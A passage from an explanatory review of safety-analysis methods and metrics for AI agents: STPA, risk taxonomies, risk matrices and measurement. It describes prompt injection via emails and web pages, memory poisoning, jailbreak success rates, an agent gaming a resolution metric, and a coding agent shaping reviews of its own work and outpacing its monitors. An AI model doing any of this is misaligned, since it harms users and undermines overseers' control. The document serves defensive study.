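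A less costly case involved car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices worked as designed and disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson and Thomas list the conditions under which engineers can safely study parts separately and combine the results. The parts must operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole, and have no feedback loops between them, and an analyst must be able to examine their interactions one pair of parts at a time. An agent meets none of these conditions. The model's behaviour depends on what the tools put in its prompt, the agent is a feedback loop, and the calendar leak needs the listing tool, the model and the email tool together.

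They also object to assigning failure probabilities to software, which does not fail at random the way a valve does. A language model's output often does vary at random, and testers can measure how often it goes wrong on a given prompt. But the prompts vary too, and a designer rarely knows in advance how often each kind will occur.

In STPA, the analyst first lists the losses that the people concerned would find unacceptable, and the states of the system that could lead to them. The next step is a diagram of controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. For every command, the analyst then considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

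- The controller does not give the command when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when doing so is dangerous.
- The command comes too early, too late or out of order.
- The command stops too soon or continues too long.

Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could come about, including cases in which a correct command never takes effect.

The calendar agent's command to send an email can cause harm in four ways. If the agent doesn't send the email, Bob waits in an empty room. If the email mentions the appointment, it leaks private information. If the agent sends it before the user has agreed, it may announce the wrong time. If the agent stops after the first recipient, the others hear nothing. As long as privacy is on the list of losses, the analyst has a good chance of finding the leak by checking such cases routinely, without assuming that any part has failed.

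### The calendar agent, from losses to rules

Doshi and colleagues apply a lighter version of STPA to the calendar agent, leaving out the diagram of controllers and the four types of unsafe command. They start by listing what each person affected by the agent values. They restate each value as a possible loss and look for agent behaviour that could cause it. They then derive requirements and translate these into rules that a program could enforce.

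| Person | Value | Loss | Requirement | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Privacy | Private information leaks | Notices contain only essential event details, unless the user authorises more | No email contains data that is private to its recipient |
| Other attendees | Timely communication | News of a change arrives late | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about a change | One email to every attendee directly follows each update |

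Turning the requirement into a rule matters because a program cannot check whether a detail is "essential", and a model might interpret the word too broadly. The privacy rule therefore treats every event's details as private from anyone not attending that event. Anything derived from those details is at least as private, although the user can confirm or change the label. This rule governs the flow of data, and the rule about notices governs the order of tool calls.

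Bob needs to know that the meeting has moved, but he should not learn why. A careful person would meet both duties by writing "our meeting is now at three". A crude safeguard can easily meet one and fail the other. Doshi and colleagues mention, as a conservative option, blocking all email once the agent has listed the events. That would stop the leak, but it would also stop every notice, because this agent can find a clash only by listing the events.

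They also suggest less restrictive options. The software could remove unrelated events from the prompt before the model writes the email. Developers who accept some risk could allow emails that follow an approved template or pass a keyword filter. The template seems particularly suitable here because ordinary software could fill in the new time and send the notice, without relying on the model to send or word it.

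Under a strict reading, the privacy rule forbids even the short notice, which the notification rule requires. The agent chose three o'clock because of the medical appointment, so the new time is derived from private data and, on this reading, inherits the appointment's label. Bob can also infer from the change that something came up at twelve. The user can resolve the conflict by releasing the new time. In the calendar story, the user's agreement to move the meeting could count as that release, provided that the software treats it as covering only the time.

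Doshi and colleagues sort the agent's actions into those the software always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those it refers to the user. The last group has to stay small because people who receive too many confirmation requests stop reading them. For example, an email to somebody outside the company might need confirmation, while an internal one would not.

All of this depends on the appointment being marked as private. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that currently includes only a few optional hints about what a tool does. Doshi and colleagues propose mandatory labels for a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and the trustworthiness of its output. A label can also read "unsure", which would prompt a question to the user. A company can probably trust the labels on tools it wrote itself.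 For outside tools, Doshi and colleagues suggest using trusted vendors or requiring certification, because a false label would make the rule fail without anyone noticing.

### What the formal check proves

To test the rules, Doshi and colleagues added them to their formal model of the agent, written in Alloy, a logic-based modelling language. The model defines a leak as private data reaching a tool not authorised to receive it, and Alloy's analyser searches every possible run up to a fixed size.

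The analyser found the leak when the rules were absent, and found no violations once the rules and the confirmation steps were in force. It also confirmed that useful runs remained possible, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants without a leak. This second check matters because an agent barred from doing anything would also produce no violations.

The check is exhaustive only up to its bound, so it could miss a leak that takes more steps. Doshi and colleagues do not give the bound's size. This is probably a minor concern for an agent with three tools, since design errors of this kind tend to show up in short runs.

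A bigger worry is how much the description differs from a working agent. In the Alloy model, messages carry labels that the analyser can follow. In a real agent, the calendar's contents enter the prompt along with everything else, and the language model writes new text. If it writes "he has to see a doctor", a program must decide whether those words derive from the private event. The program can treat everything the model writes after reading the calendar as private, which blocks the notice again unless the user releases it, or it can try to judge the text, which brings back the errors of an ordinary filter.

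Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept tool calls or tried the rules on real tools. They proved their result for a small design, assuming the labels are correct and the checker works. Within those limits, the proof is quite valuable because a designer learns before writing any code that privacy and notification can coexist, and which data the user has to release.

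### A coding agent inside an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much larger system than the calendar agent, which has three tools and one user. The system includes a coding agent that an AI developer uses on its own software, and the engineers, reviewers, monitors and policies around that agent. The paper defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

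They pieced together a generic developer from laws and from documents published by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They assumed it has reasonable safeguards, including automated monitoring, restricted environments for at least some agents, and human review before code enters the shared codebase. They considered FMEA and fault trees but used three other methods instead, partly because control can be lost gradually, without any single event for a fault tree to analyze.

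System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method of finding gaps in a description of how an organisation plans to run a system. Carlucci and colleagues used it to identify about 50 points on which the published arrangements were incomplete or needed checking. Four controls had no named owner: maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries, pausing or restricting the model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. They also found that public documents describe mechanisms such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands without naming anyone who keeps the underlying policies up to date.

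These are gaps in the public record, as they note, and a company may well have an owner for each control it has never mentioned publicly. Another of their findings looks weaker. They write that a named officer can expand a model's deployment but nobody has matching authority to reduce it, yet their own table of controls gives that officer the power to restrict "deployment scope".

For the STPA part, they drew a diagram with three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineer and the agent. They derived 22 unsafe control actions from eight hazards and seven commands. They then used a language model to help generate about 250 scenarios that could lead to these actions, and another instance of the model to group the scenarios into 35 general types.

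One of the eight hazards is that the agent acts faster than its overseers can respond. Carlucci and colleagues assume a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an interaction and human review, based on OpenAI's account of its own monitoring. An agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds makes 180 calls in that time. If a task lasts all day, the 30 minutes begin only when the session ends. Even if the monitor flags the right session, the reviewer makes the right decision and the stop command works, automated systems may already have picked up the harmful output. Late review is therefore a poor way to stop harm, though the assumed developer also uses blocking filters or sandboxes for its most autonomous agents.

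The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to find harm that builds up from ordinary variation, even when every control works as designed. In one of the four patterns it yielded, the same policies shape the agent's instructions, its sandbox, the review requirements and the alert thresholds. Under pressure to get work done, staff grant occasional exceptions and remove some noisy alerts, and all the safeguards loosen together in a common-cause failure that takes months to develop.

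Another pattern appears suddenly, when the company installs a more capable model but keeps monitors tuned to the old one. In the other two, the agent influences the checks on its own work. In one, tests and reviewers gradually come to judge the agent's new code against its earlier code. In the other, the agent's explanations reach the reviewer along with the code, so the reviewer tends to confirm the stated purpose and may not look much further.

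None of these patterns would appear in a test of the model alone. Most would also be hard to find in an end-to-end test of a single task, because one run won't show safeguards weakening over several months. For hazards in the organisation around an agent, analysis on paper may therefore reveal problems that testing would miss.

Carlucci and colleagues reasoned from published descriptions, whereas FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. They also had to adapt it because it normally assumes that machines behave consistently. They do not know whether the drift is happening at any real company. They report discarding two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

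### How far to trust the results

Leveson, who created STPA, and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, at much lower cost. Independent comparisons are less favorable. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision avoidance system for cars. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. By their mapping, 11 of the STPA hazards had no counterpart in the FMEA list, and 8 of the FMEA hazards were missing from the STPA list.

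STPA did somewhat better in this comparison at finding hazards that involve interactions between components, which matter most for agents. It found two that FMEA missed, and none of the hazards that only FMEA found were of this type. Two is a very small number, and a different person carried out each analysis, so the lists may differ because of the people rather than the methods.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply FMEA, fault trees and STPA to the control software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students, who had little or no experience with the methods, identified more software safety requirements with STPA but needed more time. That contradicts the claim of lower cost, at least for beginners. The number of requirements also doesn't show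 whether they include the important ones.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts using the same documents would plausibly draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They consider this normal for methods that rely on judgement, and they are right that a written chain from loss to scenario at least lets a critic see where the analysts used judgement. But because the hazards found depend on the analyst, such a list can't be assumed to be complete.

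Giving the work to language models does not remove the problem. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool in which models draft STPA analyses. The software creates four blanks for each listed command, one for each way the command could be unsafe, and the model must fill in each blank or explain why it does not apply. When the researchers used the tool to analyse its own design, a stronger pair of models found 26 of the 29 safety principles they were looking for, and a weaker pair found 15. The blanks keep a model from skipping a listed command, but they do not help if the model leaves a command off the list.

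Neither the calendar study nor the coding-agent study gives a probability. The Alloy search shows only whether a leak is possible. Carlucci and colleagues left their findings unranked because a ranking would require incident histories, monitoring volumes and review records that only the developers have. FMEA and fault trees produce numbers, but for a new agent most of the inputs would be guesses.

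An analyst can still give testers specific situations to try. With the calendar agent, testers could set up a private appointment that clashes with a colleague's meeting and repeat the test often enough to count the leaks. With the coding agent, they might introduce a harmful change at the start of a long session and measure how long it takes somebody to stop it.

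## Taxonomies that sort agent risks by layer

An analyst who works from one agent's design has to start again with every new agent. A taxonomy is a ready-made list of what can go wrong, so a company can apply it to all its agents. Taxonomies work best for hazards with one location or one cause. A system-level hazard often has several of each, so analysts may put it in different categories or find none that fits.

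Three cases show how well a scheme sorts risks by layer. In the first, the calendar agent tells Bob about the clinic. In the second, an outsider inserts a false bank account number for a supplier into a purchasing agent's long-term memory, and the agent pays into that account weeks later. In the third, a research agent gets a figure wrong, and the agents that analyse and write up its findings use the wrong figure.

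### Four ways to divide the field

Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA and Lakera sort risks in a table with four columns (tools, the model, memory and the system as a whole) and three rows (low, medium and high impact). They wrote it for companies that deploy agents at scale, and they base their rules for placing risks on "enterprise readiness". They do not spell out these rules, which makes it hard for anyone else to place a new risk. They do list factors that should influence a risk's priority, including how independently the agent acts, how sensitive its data is and how much a fix would cost.

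*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) introduces the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, developed by researchers at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and a Singapore university. The framework starts from what an agent can do and covers risks from three kinds of element. Components are the model, tools, instructions and memory. Design covers how agents connect, what each may access and how people monitor them. Capabilities are the actions an agent can take on its own, such as running code, making payments or searching the web. Khoo and colleagues assess capabilities rather than individual tools because many search tools do the same job, while a single tool for a code-hosting site can do many different ones. Separate rules for every tool would also soon be out of date.

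The analyst then considers three failure modes, which GovTech Singapore's *Risks of agentic systems* illustrates with invented cases. In an agent failure, a customer service agent refunds every complaint to raise its resolution rate. In external manipulation, an email agent obeys instructions hidden in an incoming message. In a tool or resource malfunction, a slow database causes a batch of customer requests to fail. A risk enters the organisation's risk register only if it has an element, a failure mode and at least one harmful result, such as a data breach. Khoo and colleagues call this result the hazard, though others would call it the harm. They also advise keeping only risks that research or a real case supports. Their draft register has 46 entries, each with recommended controls.

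Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, built their scheme from a review of 128 papers on agent security. They arrange seven risks roughly in the order in which an attack unfolds:

- The attack surface consists of untrusted interfaces, such as websites, stored memories and outside tools.
- The model risks are following the wrong instructions, letting data flow without restriction, and making mistakes.
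- The consequences are leaks of private data, unauthorised actions or corrupted data, and exhausted resources.

A separate list of six attack vectors covers how an attacker gets in. Kim and colleagues apply the scheme to a real case, EchoLeak. A malicious document in a company email entered through an untrusted interface, data flowed freely through the agent's retrieval system, and private information ended up on the attacker's server without the user doing anything.

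OWASP (2025), an open community of security specialists, lists ten agent risks without sorting them by layer: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. OWASP presents the list as a response to incidents, and SecurityInfoWatch's *OWASP Releases First Top 10 List Targeting Security Risks* (2025) reports that more than 100 industry leaders contributed. The list dates from December 2025 and is still OWASP's current list for agents. The update OWASP (2026) announced in September was to a separate list, for applications of language models in general.

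OWASP's entries are of different kinds. Memory poisoning is a method of attack, an insecure message channel is a weakness, and a cascading failure is a way for damage to spread, so one incident can belong under several entries. The two schemes are also not independent. Kim and colleagues used OWASP's names for risks as search terms when they looked for papers, so agreement between the schemes on a risk is weaker evidence than it may look.

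### Where the three cases fit

| Scheme | Calendar leak | Poisoned memory entry | One agent's error spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Three possible entries, with three different grades | Memory, medium impact | No entry for an honest mistake |
| Khoo and colleagues | Capability: exposure of sensitive data | Component: poisoned memory | Design: cascading errors |
| Kim and colleagues | Consequence: private data leakage | An attack vector, not a risk | A link between risks |
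| OWASP | Tool misuse is probably the nearest | Memory and context poisoning | Cascading failures |

The poisoned memory entry is the easiest to place because it sits in one identifiable part of the agent. Only Kim and colleagues' taxonomy makes placing it harder. Their "memory poisoning" involves an attacker who can alter the memory directly, the strongest type of attacker in their taxonomy. If the outsider only wrote a document that the purchasing agent read and saved, the attack looks more like their "malicious data injection", which includes false values for financial details. The altered memory then counts as corrupted data, which is a consequence. The same false account number can therefore be classified as a means of attack or as a result, depending on which stage of the attack the analyst examines.

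The spreading error fits readily into two of the schemes. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes OWASP's cascading failures as errors in one agent that propagate through connected workflows, as the wrong figure did. Ghosh and colleagues name "cascading action chains" among the risks unique to agents, but their table has no such entry. Its nearest entries, a compromised agent and poisoned communication, suggest an attack, whereas the research agent made a mistake. Kim and colleagues use "cascade" to mean that one type of risk leads to another, as when an untrusted website leads to a wrong instruction and then to a leak. An analyst could file the original mistake under their model risks and the damage under consequences, but the error's spread from agent to agent would only be a link between the two, with no category of its own.

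The calendar leak is the hardest to classify. In the table by Ghosh and colleagues, it could be an untrusted data exchange, a low-impact tool risk that they define as sensitive data passing between agent and tools without proper authorisation. It could also be a confidential data risk, which is a medium-impact model risk, or a case of tool chaining, which has high impact. Analysts could therefore give the same leak different priorities depending on which category they choose.

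One entry in Khoo and colleagues' register, the exposure of sensitive data through file or database access, describes the outcome well. But every entry needs a failure mode, so the analyst has to call the leak an agent failure, although no part failed. Khoo and colleagues do recognise "combinatorial risks" from interacting capabilities, but they count them among the residual risks, which a team assesses after putting the controls in place. One control denies agents access to sensitive data unless they strictly need it. The calendar agent does need it, so this control would not have helped.

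Kim and colleagues define "unconstrained data flow" as data flowing from an untrusted interface. The term describes the leak well, but the appointment came from the user, so the definition doesn't cover it, and none of their attack vectors applies. OWASP's list has a similar gap, since its entries on leaks concern stolen access or manipulated users. These gaps are understandable because security specialists wrote both schemes about attackers, but a company that relied on either one alone could easily overlook accidents.

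### Odd placements in NVIDIA's table

Tool chaining, in which an agent uses several tools in sequence, appears in the tools column, although it requires at least two tools and a model to choose them. Elsewhere in the paper, Ghosh and colleagues list it among the emergent risks of agent workflows, which suggests that it belongs under the system. They don't explain why they put it under tools, but it may be because the evidence for it is in the record of tool calls. If a company gives each column to a different team, the people responsible for tools may test them one at a time, and Spera's theorem shows why that can miss a dangerous combination.

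Agent deception appears twice, graded high impact under the model and medium impact under the system. The two entries could describe different risks, such as a model misleading its user and an agent misleading another agent. If so, the grades seem reversed, because the text calls deception among several agents "very high impact". The definitions accompanying the table do not clarify the difference, since all nine concern tools and actions. Self-learning also appears under both model and system, with matching grades.

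Ghosh and colleagues do give a reason for grading prompt injection low. They write that resistance to it is one of several things that "can be low impact but important to measure". Yet one of their examples is an agent that reads a hidden instruction on a web page and transfers the user's money. On the most charitable reading, the grade covers only the injection, and its consequences, such as an agent misusing its permissions, are graded in another cell of the table. That convention would work if analysts always traced an injection through to its consequences, but a reader who uses the rows as a list of priorities would leave prompt injection, the most common way to attack an agent, until last.

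A fixed grade also conflicts with the paper's own definition of risk as dependent on context and controls. Khoo and colleagues have the organisation score each risk for the particular agent, which is better but has its own difficulties.

### Scoring an entry in the register

GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* applies the framework to a fact-checking system the agency built from six agents. One breaks a statement into claims, others decide which claims need checking and search for evidence, and another judges whether each claim is true. The team scores every risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, writes the two scores as a product, and keeps only risks that score above 3 × 3.

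The entry for spreading errors covers pipelines in which each stage accepts the previous stage's output as correct. The team rates its impact 3, because a mistake in splitting up a claim could affect all the later checks. They rate its likelihood only 2, because having several agents provides "some redundancy and cross-checking opportunities". The product is 6, below the threshold of 9, so the team assigns the risk no controls. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 × 5, or 20.

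Six of the 35 risks on the list remain, including hallucination, with a score of 16. The team had dropped the spread of hallucinations from the list because it counted on cross-checking as a safeguard. At the final step, however, it names three key residual risks, and one is "cascading hallucination", in which early false information passes through several verification steps. The team now calls this particularly likely for new or complex claims and doubts that cross-checking will always catch it.

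The same hazard gets a different score in Khoo and colleagues' example of a hypothetical research agent. They give cascading errors 4 for impact and 4 for likelihood, because nothing in the design requires the later agents to check the earlier ones. The difference is reasonable, since the other system has cross-checks. But the likelihood score depends on how well the team believes the cross-checks work, and the team could test that belief by planting errors and counting how many get through.

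Some of the scores look arbitrary. For a hypothetical coding agent, Khoo and colleagues rate the unintended deletion of data 4 out of 5 for likelihood, even though they describe such failures as "relatively rare and not easily reproduced". They also count 48 applicable risks for this agent in a register of 46, and their list of relevant risks for the research agent includes numbers 53 and 54, which do not exist. These errors are probably left over from an earlier version. They acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

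### Why multiplying ranks can mislead

Scores from 1 to 5 are ranks. They put risks in order, but an impact of 4 need not be twice as bad as an impact of 2, so the product of two ranks has no clear meaning. Suppose that an impact of 5 stands for a loss of $10 million and an impact of 3 for $100,000, while a likelihood of 2 stands for a 1% chance per year and a likelihood of 4 for a 30% chance:

| | Score | Expected loss per year |
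|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5 × 2 = 10 | $10 million × 1% = $100,000 |
| Risk B | 3 × 4 = 12 | $100,000 × 30% = $30,000 |

Risk B has the higher score, but Risk A costs more than three times as much. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this risk inversion and demonstrates it with a table from an American military standard. The scores in failure mode and effects analysis have the same weakness.

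Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, adds that such tables are popular but that little research has rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. As Talbot points out, Cox still recommends using them, but "with caution" and with an explanation of the judgements behind them.

Multiplying the scores does no harm in the fact-checker's case. All six risks that the team kept score at least 4 on both scales, and none of the 29 it dropped scores above 3 on either. Any other numbers that kept the ranks in the same order would separate the same two groups, provided the team set the cutoff between them. The objection matters when one risk is more severe and another is more likely.

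Khoo and colleagues avoid the multiplication by setting separate minimums for impact and likelihood. Their research agent has to address only risks that score at least 3 for impact and at least 4 for likelihood. The arithmetic is simpler, but the rule excludes every rare catastrophe, since a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would not qualify. An organisation could fix this by always keeping risks with the highest impact. Neither multiplication nor separate minimums would account for combinations, because the team scores each entry on its own. An agent's access to private events and its ability to send email could both fall below the threshold, and the team would never score the leak they make possible together.

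### Few general frameworks cover agents

Companies will find less help with agent risks outside these specialised schemes. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares its categories with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. All three work at Eticas, which sells AI audits. The paper reports close matches for bias, privacy and security in at least ten frameworks. For risks specific to agents, it reports close matches in five, weaker matches in two (the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of the American standards agency NIST) and none in the other eleven.

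They explain the gap by timing, since binding rules take years to negotiate and agents came into wide use in about eighteen months. This is plausible, but their table doesn't fully support their account. They write that the four frameworks with direct coverage all date from 2025 or later, while the table includes a fifth, AIR 2024, a list of risks from government and company policies that was published a year earlier.

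A blank cell means only that a framework has no category matching the one for agents, and general duties on accuracy or security may still apply to an agent. The company's auditors also did the matching by hand and describe it as tentative. Galdon Clavell and colleagues disclose their commercial interest, which is relevant because a shortage of guidance on agents benefits their business. Their own taxonomy has a category for agents, but that category is not among the five core areas for which they describe a working method of assessment.

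### What a category needs before anyone can measure it

Galdon Clavell and colleagues' more useful contribution is a way to turn a named risk into a number. They argue that most taxonomies mix harms with the mechanisms that cause them, so testers cannot tell what to measure. In their scheme, each risk is a harm with its own list of mechanisms. They split a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks if testers would always assess them together.

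The worked example is the leakage of personal data, using published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers put an email address into the model's prompt and then tried to get the model to reveal it. The model never did so when they simply asked, but it did in 51% of trials after they showed it one example of such a disclosure, and in 84% after three. These numbers have a clear meaning because the testers had set a decision rule (the address appears in the output), a place to observe it (the model's answer) and a unit to count (the trial).

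An agent needs the same three things, but the right place to look is often outside the model. For the three cases, they might be:

| | Decision rule | Where to observe it | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar leak | An email reveals an event's details to someone not attending it, without the user's permission | The text that reaches the email tool | Leaks per clash with a private event |
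| Poisoned memory entry | The agent acts on a stored fact from a source with no authority to set it | The memory when the agent saves the fact, and the later payment | Wrong payments per planted fact |
| Spreading error | A later agent uses the wrong figure without correcting it | Messages between agents, and the final report | Planted errors that reach the report |

Testers need to check the memory case at two points, possibly weeks apart, because the saved entry may never affect a payment, and a wrong payment may have another cause. The calendar rule still takes some judgement. Two people may disagree about whether an email saying that the user "has to see someone at noon" reveals anything. Before relying on the count, the testers should have two people judge the same emails separately and see how often they agree.

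The choice of unit can change the result as much as the choice of rule. Suppose the calendar agent sends 1,000 notices and five of them leak private information. The leak rate is 0.5% of all notices. But if only 20 of the notices followed a clash with a private appointment, the agent leaked in 25% of the cases where it could have.

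## Metrics for components, models and whole systems

Because the choice of unit matters so much, the table lists each metric's numerator and denominator, where testers observe it, and the main thing it misses.

| Level | Hazard | Metric | Numerator / denominator | Where observed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Wrong tool | Tool-selection accuracy | Calls to a suitable tool / all tool calls | Log of tool calls | The right tool doing harm |
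| Component | Bad arguments | Argument error rate | Calls with missing or invalid arguments / all tool calls | Input to the tool | Valid arguments that do harm |
| Component | Unsupported claims | Retrieval grounding | Claims that the retrieved text supports / all claims checked | Retrieved text and answer | False sources |
| Component | Poisoned memory | Poisoned memories acted on | Tasks that act on a planted entry / tasks that retrieve one | Memory store and later actions | Entries that no test task retrieves |
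| Model | Help with harm | Refusal rate | Harmful requests refused / harmful requests | Model's reply | Harm split into innocent requests |
| Model | Needless refusal | Wrongful refusal rate | Harmless requests refused / harmless requests | Model's reply | Poor or partial help |
| Model | Giving in to attacks | Attack success rate on prompts | Attempts that reach their goal / all attempts | Model's reply | What tools would do with the reply |
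| System | Harmful outcome | Harmful final states | Runs that end in a harmful state / all runs | Files, accounts and sent mail | Harm along the way |
| System | Broken rules | Trajectory violation rate | Runs with at least one violation / all runs | Full trajectory | Harm that no rule forbids |
| System | Work left undone | Authorised tasks completed | Authorised tasks completed / authorised tasks set | Final state | Side effects |
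| System | Late discovery | Time to detection | Harmful runs noticed within a set time / all harmful runs | Alerts and reviews | Damage before the alert |
| System | Spreading fault | Reach of a fault | Parts that show the fault / parts that could show it | Messages between parts | How bad each effect is |

The first four measurements are component metrics because testers take them at the boundary of one part, such as a tool or a memory store. The model still influences all four, because it picks the tool, fills in the arguments, writes the claims and acts on the memories. Ghosh and colleagues define a tool-selection error as the choice of an unsuitable tool, and their argument errors include a wrong number of arguments or a value outside the valid range. The calendar agent would score perfectly on both metrics even in a run where it leaks the appointment. Grounding scores can mislead in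 a similar way. When the purchasing agent pays into the account that an outsider planted in its memory, the payment counts as grounded because the account number matches the stored memory.

A model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate, so testers need to report wrongful refusals alongside that rate. The success rate of prompt attacks depends heavily on whether it is measured per attempt or per attacker. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. In November 2026, it was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. But attackers can try more than once. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming figures, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once.

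At system level, grading a run by its final state can give a different result from grading it by its trajectory. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) therefore grades each run with one program that checks the final state and another that reads the databases, the log of calls and the agent's messages. If an agent repeats a payment request without checking whether the first one went through, but happens to pay only once, it passes the first check and fails the second.

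Average time to detection can mislead because some harm is never detected. If a monitor flags half of the harmful runs within a minute and misses the rest, its average delay is under a minute because the average covers only the flagged runs. The share of harmful runs detected within a set time avoids this problem. That time should be measured from the first harmful action, which may come late in a run. Among 8,815 unsafe runs of sales agents in *R2A-Sales* (2026), only 16% contained an identified violation by the second turn of the conversation, but 89% did by the fourth, so testers who stopped after two turns would have missed most of the unsafe runs.

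Ghosh and colleagues measure how far a fault spreads by dividing the number of stages at which an attack succeeded by the number of stages in the workflow. They define the overall attack success rate as the share of attacks that the system detects or blocks, but report the opposite in their results, which shows why definitions need checking.

### The probability that a fault becomes a harm

None of these metrics connects a measurement at one level with a result at another. The metric that does so is the probability of harm at the output, given a fault at a named part:

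P(harm | fault) = runs with the fault that end in the harm / all runs with the fault

To measure how often a fault causes harm, testers plant the fault, run the whole agent many times and count the harmful results. They also need to run the agent without the fault, since the harm may occur anyway.

Suppose events in the calendar agent's system carry privacy labels, and a filter blocks emails containing details from events labelled private. A fault in the listing tool drops the label from a medical appointment. The numbers in this example are invented. The testers create 400 clashes between the appointment and a meeting, first with the label missing and then with the label in place.

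| | Label missing | Label in place |
|---|---|---|
| Clashes | 400 | 400 |
| Notices in which the model mentions the appointment | 120 (30%) | 80 (20%) |
| Of these, notices that get past the filter | 90 (75%) | 4 (5%) |
| Leaks per clash | 22.5% | 1% |

The probability of a leak given the missing label is 90/400, or 22.5%. Multiplying the two steps, 30% × 75%, gives the same result, but only if the filter's miss rate comes from runs with the same fault. A tester who measured the filter separately, with correct labels, would find a miss rate of 5% and predict a leak rate of 30% × 5% = 1.5%. The real rate is 15 times higher because the missing label also weakens the filter.

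To get from this probability to a risk, the testers need to know how often the fault occurs. If the listing tool drops the label in 2% of clashes, the overall leak rate is

2% × 22.5% + 98% × 1% = 0.45% + 0.98% = 1.43%

About two thirds of the leaks happen when no part is faulty, so repairing the listing tool would reduce the leak rate only from 1.43% to 1%. An assessor who added up the effects of known faults would get 0.45% and miss the rest, which is the original calendar leak. The linking probability is therefore good for deciding which faults to repair first, but calculating the total also requires the harm rate of an agent with no faulty parts.

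### Poisoned memories as a measured case

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured a linking probability of this kind. Agents worked through sequences of tasks in separate sessions, and only a memory store carried information between them. The researchers added a malicious instruction to one tool result in the first session and checked whether the agent later retrieved it and acted on it. They compared five memory systems on 93 task sequences, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the model.

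| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieve the instruction | Of those, tasks that act on it | Share of all later tasks that act on it | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |

The first two percentages multiply to give the third. In four of the systems, the agent acted on the instruction in slightly less than a quarter of the tasks in which the system retrieved it. Graphiti did better than A-MEM because it retrieved the instruction less often. The model was no more resistant once the instruction was in its prompt.

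The ranking changes again depending on whether failures are counted by task or by sequence. Letta looks worse than Graphiti per task (15% against 8%) but better per sequence (17% against 25%), because its failures were concentrated in fewer sequences. A company that resets its agent's memory after every incident would probably care more about the number of affected sequences, while one that might not notice an incident for weeks would care more about the number of affected tasks.

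A linking probability also depends on the fault and the setting. When Yang and colleagues used an automated process to improve the malicious instruction, Letta's retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%, but the share of retrievals that the agent acted on rose from 24% to 64%. As a result, 46% of Letta's later tasks were affected, the highest rate of the five systems. Letta's rate was zero in another test, where the tasks came from several domains and the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. The subject of the later tasks can also matter. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), an external memory manager retrieved planted entries for 90–95% of later questions on a related subject, but for only 3–8% of questions on a distant one.

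Studies can use the same name for different metrics. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), "retrieval success" means that a stored entry changed the agent's behaviour, while Yang and colleagues use the term to mean only that the agent retrieved the entry from memory.

### How many runs a claim needs

An agent's average score can stay stable across runs while its results on individual cases vary a lot. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, one agent went through the same 32 cases five times. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16, yet its overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. Despite this variation, many published scores come from a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

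Testers often want to claim that a harm is rare because they never saw it. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 runs, this limit is about 1%. An agent that fails in 1% of runs would get through 300 runs without a failure about one time in 20. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses the rule to plan a few hundred runs for each condition where the goal is to show that the damage rate is below 1%.

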